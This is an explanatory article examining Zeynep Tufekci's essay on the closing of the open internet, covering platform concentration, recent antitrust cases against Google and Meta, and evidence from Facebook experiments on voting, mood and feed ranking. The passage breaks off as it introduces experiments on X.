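# Zeynep Tufekci's "As the Pirates Become CEOs": The Closing of the Open Internet

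## What does the essay argue, and what does its title mean?

*As the Pirates Become CEOs: The Closing of the Open Internet* is an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci about the move of online life from independent websites to the services of a few large companies. It appeared in the Winter 2016 issue of *Dædalus*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Tufekci, who comes from Istanbul, was a computer programmer before she turned to social science. At the time of the essay, she was an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and had a forthcoming book on online protest movements. She is now a professor at Princeton and a columnist for *The New York Times*.

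The whole issue of *Dædalus* was about the internet. Its guest editors were Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, and David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had worked on the internet's design since the mid-1970s. One theme they draw from the seven essays in their *Introduction* (Benkler and Clark, 2016) is that "the technical is political". Whoever decides how a network works also partly decides who can do what on it, so governments, companies and users fight over its design.

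Clark's own essay gives a basic example, which Wladawsky-Berger (2016) explains in a commentary on the issue. Engineers designed the telephone network to carry calls, but they designed the internet to carry data of any kind and left the programs at either end to interpret it. That choice made it easy to invent new uses, but it also meant that nobody in particular was responsible for security. In a companion essay, *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power*, Benkler (2016) argues that the first internet spread power widely, but that mobile phones, cloud computing and marketing based on personal data have since added "control points", places in a network from which an owner can limit or steer what others do. He grants that the design that let individuals publish freely also helped criminals and spammers.

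### The argument

Tufekci applies this way of thinking to public debate. This account of her argument rests on the essay's abstract and opening and on the editors' introduction. She begins with the open internet, a network on which anyone can publish and link without a single company's permission. It runs on shared public protocols, which are agreed rules for exchanging data between computers, and anyone who follows them can put up a site that any other user can reach. Tufekci argues that a networked public sphere developed on this network, made up of online spaces where citizens discussed public matters and found one another. The people with the most to gain were those with little or no access to newspapers and television, including dissidents.

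As the internet matured, a few platforms increasingly replaced this scattered arrangement. A platform here is a privately owned service through which many people publish, find and exchange information under the owner's rules. Tufekci's main examples are Facebook and Google, which depend on advertising revenue and by 2016 shaped what billions of people saw and did online. In her abstract, she attributes the shift to network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join it, and to closed platforms being easier to use.

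Tufekci is concerned about what platform owners can do once everyone has joined. They arrange the user's experience according to their own values and priorities. Sometimes they use algorithmic filtering, in which software selects and ranks what each person sees, or computational inference, which uses the traces people leave online to statistically predict traits they have not disclosed. According to Benkler and Clark, she compares how Twitter and Facebook directed attention to the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, examines new ways of manipulating shoppers and voters, and discusses how security lapses shift power from one party to another.

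The word "closing" is slightly misleading, because the protocols stayed open. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Benkler says that the internet protocol is still open, as is the body of engineers that maintains such standards, but that the new control points are elsewhere. In 2016 anyone could still start a blog, but people might not read it. Tufekci opens the essay with a man who discovered this.

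### Two bloggers who came back

In spring 2011, a few months after Hosni Mubarak lost power, Tufekci went to Cairo and interviewed a pioneer of Egyptian blogging whom she calls Hani. He had started blogging in the early 2000s, when the authorities did not yet understand the medium and left most bloggers alone. But the government noticed Hani, tried him for insulting Mubarak and imprisoned him for years. He came out in November 2010, still defiant. He never asked for a pseudonym, but Tufekci explains in a note that she used one so that clumsy repressive governments searching Google would not confuse her arguments with his views.

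Before Hani went to prison, his blog had been a busy meeting place. Tufekci retells the Cairo episode almost word for word in her 2017 book, *Twitter and Tear Gas*, which includes the rest of his story. He went back to blogging with enthusiasm but found his site and the other Egyptian blogs deserted. He asked her, "Where is everybody?" and then answered that they were on Facebook.

Hani says his readers had moved, each going where the others were going, so he could do little from his old web address to bring them back. He is a good witness because he was absent during the change and saw the web before and after it, while people who lived through it saw it happen gradually.

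Hani is only one blogger, and any blogger who disappears for years might lose his readers. But there is independent evidence that people had left Egyptian blogs in general. Faris, Kelly and colleagues (2016) mapped the Arab networked public sphere and found that blogging had declined over the previous five years, and that Twitter and Facebook now hosted a large part of the discussion. Their maps covered blogs across the region and Twitter in Egypt, Tunisia and Bahrain, but not Facebook. The study is therefore better evidence that people left the blogs than of what they did on Facebook, the platform Hani named.

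The essay also deals with Iran. Benkler and Clark report that Tufekci describes how the move from blogs to Facebook changed online publication in both countries, but they don't say whose experience she draws on for Iran. It is most likely that of Hossein Derakhshan, an Iranian-Canadian writer known as Iran's "blogfather", who appears beside Hani in the book. His site at one point drew 20,000 visitors a day, according to a 2017 interview with him, Nieman Storyboard's *5(ish) Questions*. Iran jailed him in November 2008, with a sentence of nearly twenty years, mostly for his blog posts. The country's supreme leader pardoned him in 2014. Tufekci didn't hear the story from Derakhshan himself until 2016, so if he is in the essay, she probably drew on his own essay, *The Web We Have to Save*, which had attracted attention in July 2015.

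That essay is an argument as well as a memoir. Its subtitle, given in full in a Global Voices (2015) report on his return, describes the web he loved as rich, diverse and free, and says that it is dying. Shostack + Friends Blog (2015) reproduces two of his complaints: his pages on Twitter and Facebook had to follow a look that the companies' designers chose, and he feared that gathering information in a few places made it easier for things to disappear.

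The second of these needs qualifying, because his example of a disappearance is what his own hosting service did after his arrest. Independent sites also depended on companies, though much less than Facebook users do. A blogger who has kept a copy can set up the same site with another host, while someone who leaves Facebook leaves the readers behind.

Derakhshan did what Hani's answer seems to recommend. When nobody came to his revived blog, he took his writing to Facebook. There, as Tufekci tells it in the book, his posts vanished, because Facebook's software favoured material that people "liked" and his serious subjects drew few likes. He told her the web was turning into a kind of television, and he wondered whether Iran's rulers would even need to censor it. He had gone to where the audience was and still couldn't reach it, which he put down to algorithmic filtering. That is a separate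 problem from the network effect through which Hani had lost his audience.

I̶t is harder to be confident about the second diagnosis than the first.

A writer whose posts get no response can't tell whether the software hid them or his friends scrolled past them, and Derakhshan had been away for six years.

The move to Facebook also had benefits for Egyptian dissidents. Tufekci notes in the essay's first paragraph that a Facebook page would set off the revolution within months of Hani's release. She writes in the book that many Egyptians had joined the site to keep up with family and friends, and came across political material incidentally. In a survey of Tahrir Square protesters that she helped to analyse, more than a quarter had first heard of the protests on Facebook. The site drew people away from Hani's blog, but it also brought politics to people who might never have visited a blog.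 The networked public sphere passed into private hands as it grew. In the book, she compares this to political gatherings moving from public squares to shopping malls, where the crowd may be larger but the owner does not guarantee freedom of speech.

### Pirates and CEOs

The pirates in the title are probably the programmers and founders who once saw themselves as outsiders to big business and government, and the CEOs are the same people, or their successors, at the head of companies like Facebook and Google. This has to be inferred, because Tufekci doesn't mention pirates in the abstract or the opening story, and Benkler and Clark don't explain the word when they summarise her argument. The title can't be about Hani or Derakhshan, since neither became a chief executive.

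Such people did have an outsider creed. Its best-known slogan, "information wants to be free", goes back to Stewart Brand, a writer and publisher, who said it to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak in 1984 at a conference for hackers, meaning inventive programmers. The phrase became a central ethos for early internet inventors, activists and entrepreneurs, according to Schneier on Security's *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt* (2024). It is easy to turn this history into a story of corruption. Noah (2026), for example, in *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, presents the industry's leaders as counterculture idealists who turned into greedy monopolists.

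Fred Turner, a professor of communication at Stanford who has spent much of his career on the history behind that story, thinks it is wrong about the beginning. In an interview that Technoccult (2014) quotes, he says that the research world that produced computing, much of it military and industrial, also produced the counterculture. He calls the usual summary of his work, that the hippies gave us computing, a great mistake.

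Turner (2019), in *Machine Politics*, traces this history. During the Second World War, American intellectuals who feared that radio and film made people obedient looked for media that would let people choose what to pay attention to. After the war, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on anti-aircraft defence, described society as a system of information exchanges that computers could help keep in balance. His books reached the communes of the late 1960s through the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to useful tools that Brand and his wife Lois began publishing in 1968. In the mid-1980s Brand helped design the WELL, an early online discussion system, and some of its members saw it as a new way to continue the communes' work.

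Turner's objection is based on what these communards believed about politics. Unlike the New Left, whose activists formed parties and wrote manifestos, the people Turner calls the New Communalists wanted to do away with politics and hold their communities together with a shared state of mind and well-chosen tools. People who distrust the state and think engineering can do the work of government have no particular reason to object when a private company does the engineering. Turner argues that this is how Silicon Valley came to believe that for-profit systems were the best way to improve public life, and to treat what people said about themselves as raw material to process and sell. He doesn't consider the communes a good model either, because they had few explicit rules and charismatic men usually ended up in charge.

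So the ideals could serve business without first decaying. Turner recalls in a paper on the hackers' conference that by the mid-1990s "pundits and CEOs alike" were announcing that the internet would level hierarchies, and many people expected it to end corporate power. In a 2007 mailing-list message titled *Hello out there*, he wrote that countercultural ideals and business culture had been entwined for so long that he found it hard to see them as separate. Given this history, Tufekci's title describes the pirates' promotion more than a betrayal of their ideals.

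I don't think this damages her argument.

 

In her abstract, Tufekci attributes the rise of the platforms to network effects and convenience, and neither explanation depends on the founders having had principles or abandoned them. She does not admire the old utopianism. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* she criticises John Perry Barlow's declaration that cyberspace lay beyond the reach of governments for treating people online as if they had left their bodies and social rank behind. The open internet she describes also owed much to people who were neither pirates nor CEOs. Benkler and Clark trace it to publicly funded academic researchers, who built a general system to explore what connected computers could do.

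Turner's history does help explain why so few people in the industry saw a conflict between an open network and a company that owned the place where everyone met. It explains less about why users went along. Hani's readers left his blog because their friends were on Facebook and it was easy to use, not because they were following the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

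## Why did a few companies come to control so much of the internet?

Tufekci lists network effects and convenience among other causes. According to Benkler and Clark, she also discusses security lapses and the strain that advertising puts on the open internet. They don't say she blames either for the concentration, but both could have contributed. The four explanations lead to different predictions about whether the companies on top in 2016 would still be there.

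### Network effects

In a May 2018 Frontline interview, Zeynep Tufekci called network effects probably the most important reason for the internet's centralization. She compared platforms to phone companies whose customers could only call each other, so people would join whichever one their friends used. She thinks Facebook had this kind of runaway growth between about 2004 and 2014. By the end, people who disliked its privacy policies or its algorithm felt they had to be on it anyway.

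A hypothetical example, not taken from Tufekci, illustrates how this traps people. Suppose a user has 100 contacts, 90 on a platform and 10 on an open tool, and can use only one of the two. Each contact the user can reach is worth 1, and the open tool's independence is worth another 20. The platform is then worth 90 to the user and the open tool 30.

| Where the user's contacts are | Value of using the platform | Value of using the open tool |
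|---|---|---|
| All 100 on the platform | 100 | 20 |
| 90 on the platform, 10 on the open tool | 90 | 30 |
| 60 on the platform, 40 on the open tool | 60 | 60 |
| All 100 on the open tool | 0 | 120 |

A user who leaves the platform alone sees their value fall from 90 to 30. If everyone moved together, each would have 120, compared with 100 if everyone were on the platform. So everybody can prefer the open tool and still not move. The user breaks even only once 40 contacts are on the open tool, which means 30 more people have to move first, and the early ones lose value by moving. A campaign that persuaded only 25 of them would fail, and those 25 would have good reason to go back.

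People can use two services at once, which makes them less dependent on either one, but Tufekci says in the interview that a second account is often not worth the trouble. Orkut was popular in Brazil, but Brazilians who wanted to talk to Brazilians abroad needed Facebook, and keeping up both made little sense. Orkut, which belonged to Google, lost its Brazilian users to a network that was bigger elsewhere, which also suggests that network effects don't make a leader safe.

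The phone comparison has a limit too, because phone companies connect each other's calls and email providers deliver each other's mail, so a customer of any of them can reach everyone. Network effects give one company power only if it can stop outsiders from reaching its users. If the platform in the example had to exchange messages with the open tool, the user could leave without the others and have 120 immediately.

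Network effects don't account for everything that happened to Egypt's blogs, either. The Cairo Review's *Death of the Blogosphere* reports that Nadine El Sayed, a journalism professor at the American University in Cairo, followed twelve of them closely. In 2015 seven were inactive and the other five had one or two posts a year. Hani had lost his readers, but many of the writers El Sayed followed had stopped blogging. Some bloggers had gone to jail, and many had become newspaper columnists or gone into politics.

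### Convenience

Anyone who runs an independent site has to find a host, keep the software working, deal with spam and attract readers. A platform takes over most of this work and gets control in return. In *Is the Social Web Less Surprising?*, a post on her blog Technosociology, Tufekci was sympathetic to the argument that "walled gardens" like Facebook and single-purpose apps were taking over the web. She also quoted an opposing view from the technology blogger Robert Scoble, who liked a world in which people could find everything they cared about just by opening Facebook.

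Convenience is hard to separate from network effects at Facebook, because people who joined got an easy service and access to their friends at the same time. Benkler's example of Android apps separates the two more clearly. Owners of Android phones can change a setting and install apps without using an app store, and an app mostly works the same wherever it came from. Even so, Benkler judged that most Android apps came from Google's store or Amazon's, though he had few reliable figures. He attributed this to habit and convenience, and observed that people tend to keep the default settings.

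Convenience explains why people start using a service better than it explains why they stay. If only ease mattered, users would leave as soon as an easier service appeared, and the leading company would have to keep improving to keep them. Google describes its position in search in roughly this way, arguing in its appeal against the search ruling that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

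### Advertising

Advertising makes it hard to compete on price, because a new social network can't undercut one that is free. A company that knows a lot about many people can also charge advertisers more than an independent blogger can. Benkler and Clark blame the tension between privacy and profit on users' demand for free services, which companies fund by selling user information to advertisers. They expect the tension to last unless someone finds a way for users to pay.

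Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, ran an experiment on why platforms show ads instead of charging money. They treat advertising as a price that people pay in attention. Their final sample was 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For six weeks the extension only recorded what people did. It then hid most ads for 413 of them. For another 538, it replaced many ads with ones Facebook had picked for somebody else, so they saw the same number of ads but the replacements weren't targeted at them. Each group had its own control group. The main comparison covers the first six weeks of these changes, which ran for about nineteen weeks in total.

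Before the changes, about one in eight items in the Facebook feed was an ad. Hiding ads cut the share people saw by 82 percent, but users spent only 6 percent more time on the site, and the response was still small after nineteen weeks. Poor targeting had a larger effect in the long run, when people shown mismatched ads spent 13 percent less time on the site. Few people in either group seemed to move to other platforms. A rival could therefore not expect to win many users by offering fewer ads.

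The researchers then simulated different business models and found that advertising earned about as much profit as subscriptions and left users better off, because people react much more strongly to being charged money than to seeing ads. When the simulated users could choose between ads and a paid version, similar to one that Meta (Facebook's parent company) has introduced in Europe, about 17 percent paid. So the editors' hope looks like a weak remedy, since users can already pay in some places and these estimates suggest most would rather not.

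Advertising also lets a platform vary how many ads it shows each person. About two thirds of the variation in how many ads people saw came from lasting differences between users. In the researchers' model, a platform profits from showing fewer ads to people whose presence keeps others there. A subscription usually costs everyone the same, so a platform can't use it as precisely to keep those people from leaving.

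The experiment probably understates how much some people dislike ads. The researchers recruited through Facebook ads, so anyone who blocked them never saw the invitation, and the extension only changed ads in a desktop browser. The researchers also hold the quality of posts constant when they calculate users' benefit, although they cite evidence, some of it their own, that pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favour "toxic" material. People may be happy to accept ads in exchange for a free service even as public debate, Tufekci's main concern, gets worse.

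### Insecurity

Benkler and Clark do not explain who gains from the "power shift" that security lapses cause, but large companies are a likely answer. Clark points out that nobody in particular is responsible for security on the open internet. An independent blogger therefore has to deal with break-ins and floods of hostile traffic alone, while Google can pay for a security team and spread the cost over billions of users. Each successful attack on a small site is then a reason to move to a large company's service. If this is right, concentration should increase as attacks get worse.

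Benkler lists security among the reasons businesses move to cloud computing, in which they keep their data and programs on a large provider's machines. But cloud users also become dependent on the provider. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the company that had uploaded them did not hold the rights. Collecting everyone's data in one place also makes that place worth attacking. Edward Snowden's documents revealed that the US National Security Agency had got into cloud storage at Google and Yahoo, where it could collect millions of records. Benkler argues that whoever controls such a store, lawfully or not, has power over everyone whose data is in it.

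It is hard to measure how much insecurity contributed on its own, because someone who gives up a private mail server for Gmail gets both better protection and less work, and may not know which was the reason for switching.

### Benkler's other control points

Benkler is more concerned with where a company can stop users from doing something than with why users gather in one place. He compares two attempts to block software. In March 2000, AOL tried to withdraw Gnutella, a file-sharing program that two AOL employees had put online a day earlier. AOL couldn't stop it because they had released the code under a free licence and other people were already developing it. In February 2014, Apple rejected a game that made fun of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Apple ran the store where iPhone owners got their software, so it could keep the game off their phones.

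By 2014, apps accounted for 88 percent of internet use on handheld devices, which made the app store an important control point. Mobile carriers also had control over what people could do on their phones. AT&T, for example, required Apple to stop Skype from making calls over AT&T's cellular network. Home broadband became another control point because fibre is so expensive to lay that few companies can compete. In the dial-up years, a company needed little more than a bank of modems and a phone line to sell internet access, and there were over five thousand providers.

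None of this depends on people following their friends. If all of Facebook's users moved to a better app tomorrow, most would still get it from Apple or Google. On this point, Benkler's account implies more lasting concentration than Tufekci's, and different remedies. He hoped that a free phone operating system, like the one Mozilla was developing, would limit the power of the app stores, but Mozilla gave up on phones at about the time the essay appeared. He also thought legal intervention might be needed if free systems failed to limit that power.

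### Have the same companies stayed on top?

Tufekci's argument can mean that Facebook and Google would remain dominant, or that closed platforms would, whoever owned them. Events since 2016 fit the second, broader claim better.

Google still dominates search, but network effects among users explain its dominance less well than they explain Facebook's. Nobody chooses a search engine because their friends are on it, although more searches do give Google more data with which to improve its results. Google also uses advertising money to be the most convenient option, by sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others and paying to be the default search engine on people's phones. A US judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser and allowed the revenue sharing to continue.

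Both sides have appealed. Federal enforcers want to end the revenue sharing, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want to ban Google from paying for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that without a ban, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

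A second case affects independent websites directly, because many of them sell advertising space through Google. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied together the software publishers use to sell space and the exchange that auctions it. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes how Google's rules helped it overcharge publishers. So a site could stay off Facebook, follow every open protocol and still depend on a platform for its income. Tufekci doesn't include such illegal conduct among the causes in her abstract, though she never meant the list to be complete.

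On September 2, 2026, Brinkema ordered changes to the system but refused to break it up. For six years, Google's publisher software must work with rival exchanges on the same terms as with Google's own. The phone comparison suggests this remedy, since it lets outsiders reach the network. Montoya calls the changes a good first step but would have preferred a sale, and notes that the plaintiffs had asked for the changes to last fifteen years. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that only a sale would fix the same conduct. Google is appealing in this case too. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, US agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company.

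The third failure was the case against Meta, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused of monopolizing "personal social networking services". Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in November 2025 after a trial, ruling that Meta is not a monopoly. In October 2026, the FTC was still pressing an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Boasberg judged the market as it stood by the time of the trial, so his ruling does not settle whether Facebook had a monopoly when Tufekci was writing.

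According to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta told the appeals court that friends now supply less than 15 percent of the posts in Facebook's news feed and 5 percent on Instagram. This bears directly on Tufekci's main cause, because if friends matter less, they give people less reason to stay. If each contact in the earlier example is worth only 0.2, the platform is worth 18 to the user and the open tool 22, so the user is better off leaving even if no one else does. Meta has an obvious interest in making this argument, and a few posts from close friends may matter more to people than their share of the feed suggests. But the decline in friends' share of posts fits what happened with TikTok.

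TikTok, a video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, launched outside China in 2017 and announced in 2021 that a billion people used it every month. Its software picks videos mostly from strangers, by predicting what each person will watch, so a newcomer can enjoy it without knowing anyone there. That let TikTok get around the advantage that had drawn people away from Hani's blog, and its success counts against the claim that Facebook's network would keep competitors out. But TikTok is also a closed platform that earns its money largely from advertising and decides what its users see, so people who preferred it to Facebook were not returning to the open web.

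Some people did try to build open networks. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol, and Bluesky runs on an open protocol designed to let people change provider without losing their contacts. Both resemble the open tool in the example, and both are still small compared with Facebook, which has billions of users. Bluesky has tens of millions of registered accounts, and Mastodon has fewer. Network effects could explain this, but so could convenience, because a newcomer to Mastodon has to choose a server before doing anything else.

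Even TikTok, with its huge audience, was subject to Benkler's control points. When a US law against it took effect in January 2025, Apple and Google removed it from their American app stores, and new users could not download it there for several weeks.

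## What power did the platforms gain, and how strong is the evidence?

Everyone could see Apple and Google remove TikTok from their app stores. Tufekci was more worried about power that users can't see. A platform can decide which posts get attention, infer things people never disclosed, and try to influence what they do. The evidence for the first two is much stronger than for the third.

Only the comparison of Twitter and Facebook during the Ferguson protests is certain to be in the 2016 essay; the other evidence below may not be. Tufekci's abstract and Benkler and Clark's introduction also mention inference and manipulation, but they don't name the studies she relies on. These are probably the ones she discussed in a July 2014 blog post, which Mark Carrigan's *The politics of facebook* quotes at length: a study that predicted personality from Facebook "likes", and Facebook's experiments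 on voting and on emotion.

### Ferguson on two platforms

On August 9, 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, a black teenager. Four days later, police confronted protesters there with armored vehicles and snipers, and arrested two reporters who were charging their phones in a McDonald's. Tufekci followed about a thousand people on Twitter, and that evening posts about Ferguson dominated her timeline. When she opened Facebook, where she had a mostly similar mix of friends, she found nothing about Ferguson. The New Atlantis' *Net neutrality not an issue for you?* quotes a post from that week in which she describes scrolling and refreshing in vain.

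At the time, Twitter showed the newest posts first, so whatever people wrote went straight to their followers. Facebook filtered posts with an algorithm. In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci argues that this worked against the protests. As with Derakhshan's posts, the problem was "likes", since few people want to "like" news of a teenager's death. Facebook's software also favored videos, comments and mentions of people. The "ice-bucket challenge", a charity campaign in which people filmed themselves being drenched and then named friends to go next, produced all of these, and it filled her feed. A story that starts low in the ranking also tends to sink, because fewer people see it and respond to it.

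Her best evidence is a check she also describes in the book. She overrode Facebook's default settings to get a chronological feed, and saw that some of her friends had been writing about Ferguson all along. So Facebook was at least partly responsible for the silence in her feed.

But in the 2014 post, Tufekci says that Ferguson dominated her Facebook feed the next morning, with many posts that seemed to date from the night before. She guessed that the software had moved them up as people responded to them. The book's account leaves this out, which makes it sound as if Facebook buried the story, when for her it delayed the story by a night. That is a smaller effect, though a night can matter a great deal to a protest.

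Twitter wasn't neutral either. In the same post, quoted in Nieman Lab's *Ferguson and the power of a free internet* (2014), Tufekci says that "Ferguson" trended locally on Twitter but not for the United States as a whole. She attributes this to the trending list favoring sudden spikes, while national discussion had built up over several days. In the book, she writes that the topic trended nationally and globally, and calls Twitter a platform without algorithmic filtering. The topic may have trended nationally later, but "without algorithmic filtering" describes only the timeline, since software chose the trending topics.

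This is one person's experience on one night, although she heard from many others who had noticed the same thing. An internal Facebook document that leaked in 2016 also showed posts about the ice-bucket challenge far ahead of posts about Ferguson, but that comparison doesn't separate what the software did from what people chose to post. The case shows that two designs can give the same person very different pictures of the same event, but not how often this happens.

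Tufekci also wonders in the book whether the protests would have reached the national agenda without Twitter. They might well have, because some national journalists were already in Missouri to cover tornadoes, and the police had just arrested reporters from *The Washington Post* and the *Huffington Post*, which was likely to draw coverage.

### What "likes" give away

The best-known test of computational inference is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013). They used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a Facebook app called myPersonality. The data included each person's "likes", about 170 on average, profile details and, for some, test scores or survey answers. The researchers built a table of who had liked what, compressed its 55,814 columns into 100 patterns, and used those patterns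 to predict each trait. They tested the predictions only on people whose data they had not used to fit the model.

They report that the model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85 percent of cases, gay from straight men in 88 percent, and African Americans from white Americans in 95 percent. The first figure means that if you pick one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model gives the Democrat the higher score for being a Democrat 85 percent of the time. Guessing would get 50 percent. People often misread these numbers as the share of users the model classified correctly.

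The difference is large when a trait is rare. About 4.3 percent of the men in the sample counted as gay, according to their profiles. With a score of 88 percent, a cut-off could catch roughly 80 percent of the gay men while wrongly flagging roughly 20 percent of the straight men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15 percent of the men it flagged would be gay. That list could still be very useful to an advertiser, but a government that used it to persecute people would mostly harm people it had misidentified. Kosinski and colleagues do warn that even wrong predictions could endanger someone's life.

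Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's scores when they take the same test twice, but only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The volunteers were also young, with an average age of about 26, and had chosen to install a personality app.

None of this weakens the main finding that people can't protect a secret just by keeping quiet about it. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied mostly on likes for popular pages that reveal little on their own, such as Britney Spears's.

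Facebook also wasn't the only organization that could make these inferences. Likes were public by default in 2013, and most of the study's researchers worked at a university. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a different researcher's app and used it to model voters. Nobody has shown that this changed many votes, and a campaign can know that a person is anxious or conservative without knowing what will change their mind.

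### Votes and moods

In *Engineering the Public*, published in the journal *First Monday* in July 2014, Tufekci connects inferring things about people with influencing them. Political campaigns used to target broad groups such as "soccer moms", which never fit anyone very well. She argues that those who hold the data can now model people individually, draw on behavioral science, and constantly test which messages work, all without the targets noticing. In the blog post on the same theme, she calls this perhaps the biggest shift in power between people and large institutions so far this century.

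Facebook had already shown that it could affect turnout. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that divided every adult American who opened the site on the day of the 2010 congressional elections into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

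People who saw a message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The version without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 700 Americans of voting age. Of these, 60,000 came from people who voted because they had seen the message themselves, and 280,000 came from their close friends. The researchers judged closeness by how often two people interacted on the site. *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference talk on the 2010 study and a second one in 2012, again identifies strong ties as the key to getting people to vote.

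So most of the famous number comes from the indirect estimate, which is harder to make. The direct effect is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.17 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72.

An effect this small could still decide a close election. Suppose a platform shows the message only to a million people in one state whom it predicts will support party A, and it is right about 80 percent of them. If the message raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, 3,900 more people vote, 3,120 for party A and 780 for party B. That adds 2,340 votes to party A's margin, more than the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. At the bottom of the plausible range, the same targeting would add fewer than 400 votes, too few to have changed that result.

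Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described this danger in 2014 and called it digital gerrymandering. In the 2010 experiment, by contrast, Facebook showed the message with faces to 98 percent of the users in the study, whatever their politics, and the extra votes were spread over the whole country. In her book, Tufekci points out that the 340,000 extra votes are more than four times the number that decided the 2016 presidential election. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the votes that decided 2016 were all in a few states and all for the same candidate.

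In the second experiment, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012, and counted the emotional words those users wrote (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). When Facebook hid some positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid some negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

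Tufekci writes that the experiment showed that "even people's moods" could be affected. But it measured words, and people may write more cheerfully because their friends are being cheerful, without feeling any better. The word-counting software was also first tested on diaries and other longer texts, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*. The researchers acknowledged that the effects were small but argued that they still mattered at Facebook's scale, where even tiny shifts add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is true, but the argument is weaker here than it is for votes, because an election has a threshold and a few hundred votes can decide the result. Slightly gloomier posts from many people don't obviously add up to anything.

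The experiment caused an uproar mainly because nobody had asked the users for permission. PNAS, the journal that published it, later added an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which acknowledges questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out.

### The 2020 election studies

The largest body of evidence against Tufekci's fears comes from experiments that outside academics and Meta ran together during the 2020 US election, this time with users' consent.

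For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in their study to a chronological feed for three months. Those who were switched spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they also saw about 15 percent more political content and much more content from untrustworthy sources. But their political attitudes, including how much they disliked the other party, didn't measurably change.

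In a second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced what people saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. Among 23,377 users, none of eight measures of attitudes changed. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stay off the platforms for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarization and turnout were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

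These results support one part of Tufekci's argument and weaken another. Facebook's ranking changed what people saw, and it showed them less politics than a chronological feed would have, much as it had on her own account in 2014. But it didn't change what they thought, at least not in three months. The results don't contradict the 2010 voting experiment, because a sample of about 20,000 is too small to reliably detect a 0.39-point change in turnout.

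Critics have attacked the design. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that emergency changes Meta made to its ranking around the election, in the middle of the experiment, cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter. So the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, wrote in *Independence by Permission* (2023) that the academics were rigorous but that Meta had too much say over what they could study, because only its staff knew what data existed.

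The researchers acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that an experiment on individuals can't detect effects on society as a whole. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If Facebook's ranking makes politicians and newspapers angrier because anger spreads, that affects people with a chronological feed too. The experiment also ran for three months at the end of a bitter campaign, when people's political views are hard to change.

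### Experiments on X

Two more recent experiments on X, as Twitter has been called since 2023, did find effects on attitudes. Neither team needed the company's cooperation.

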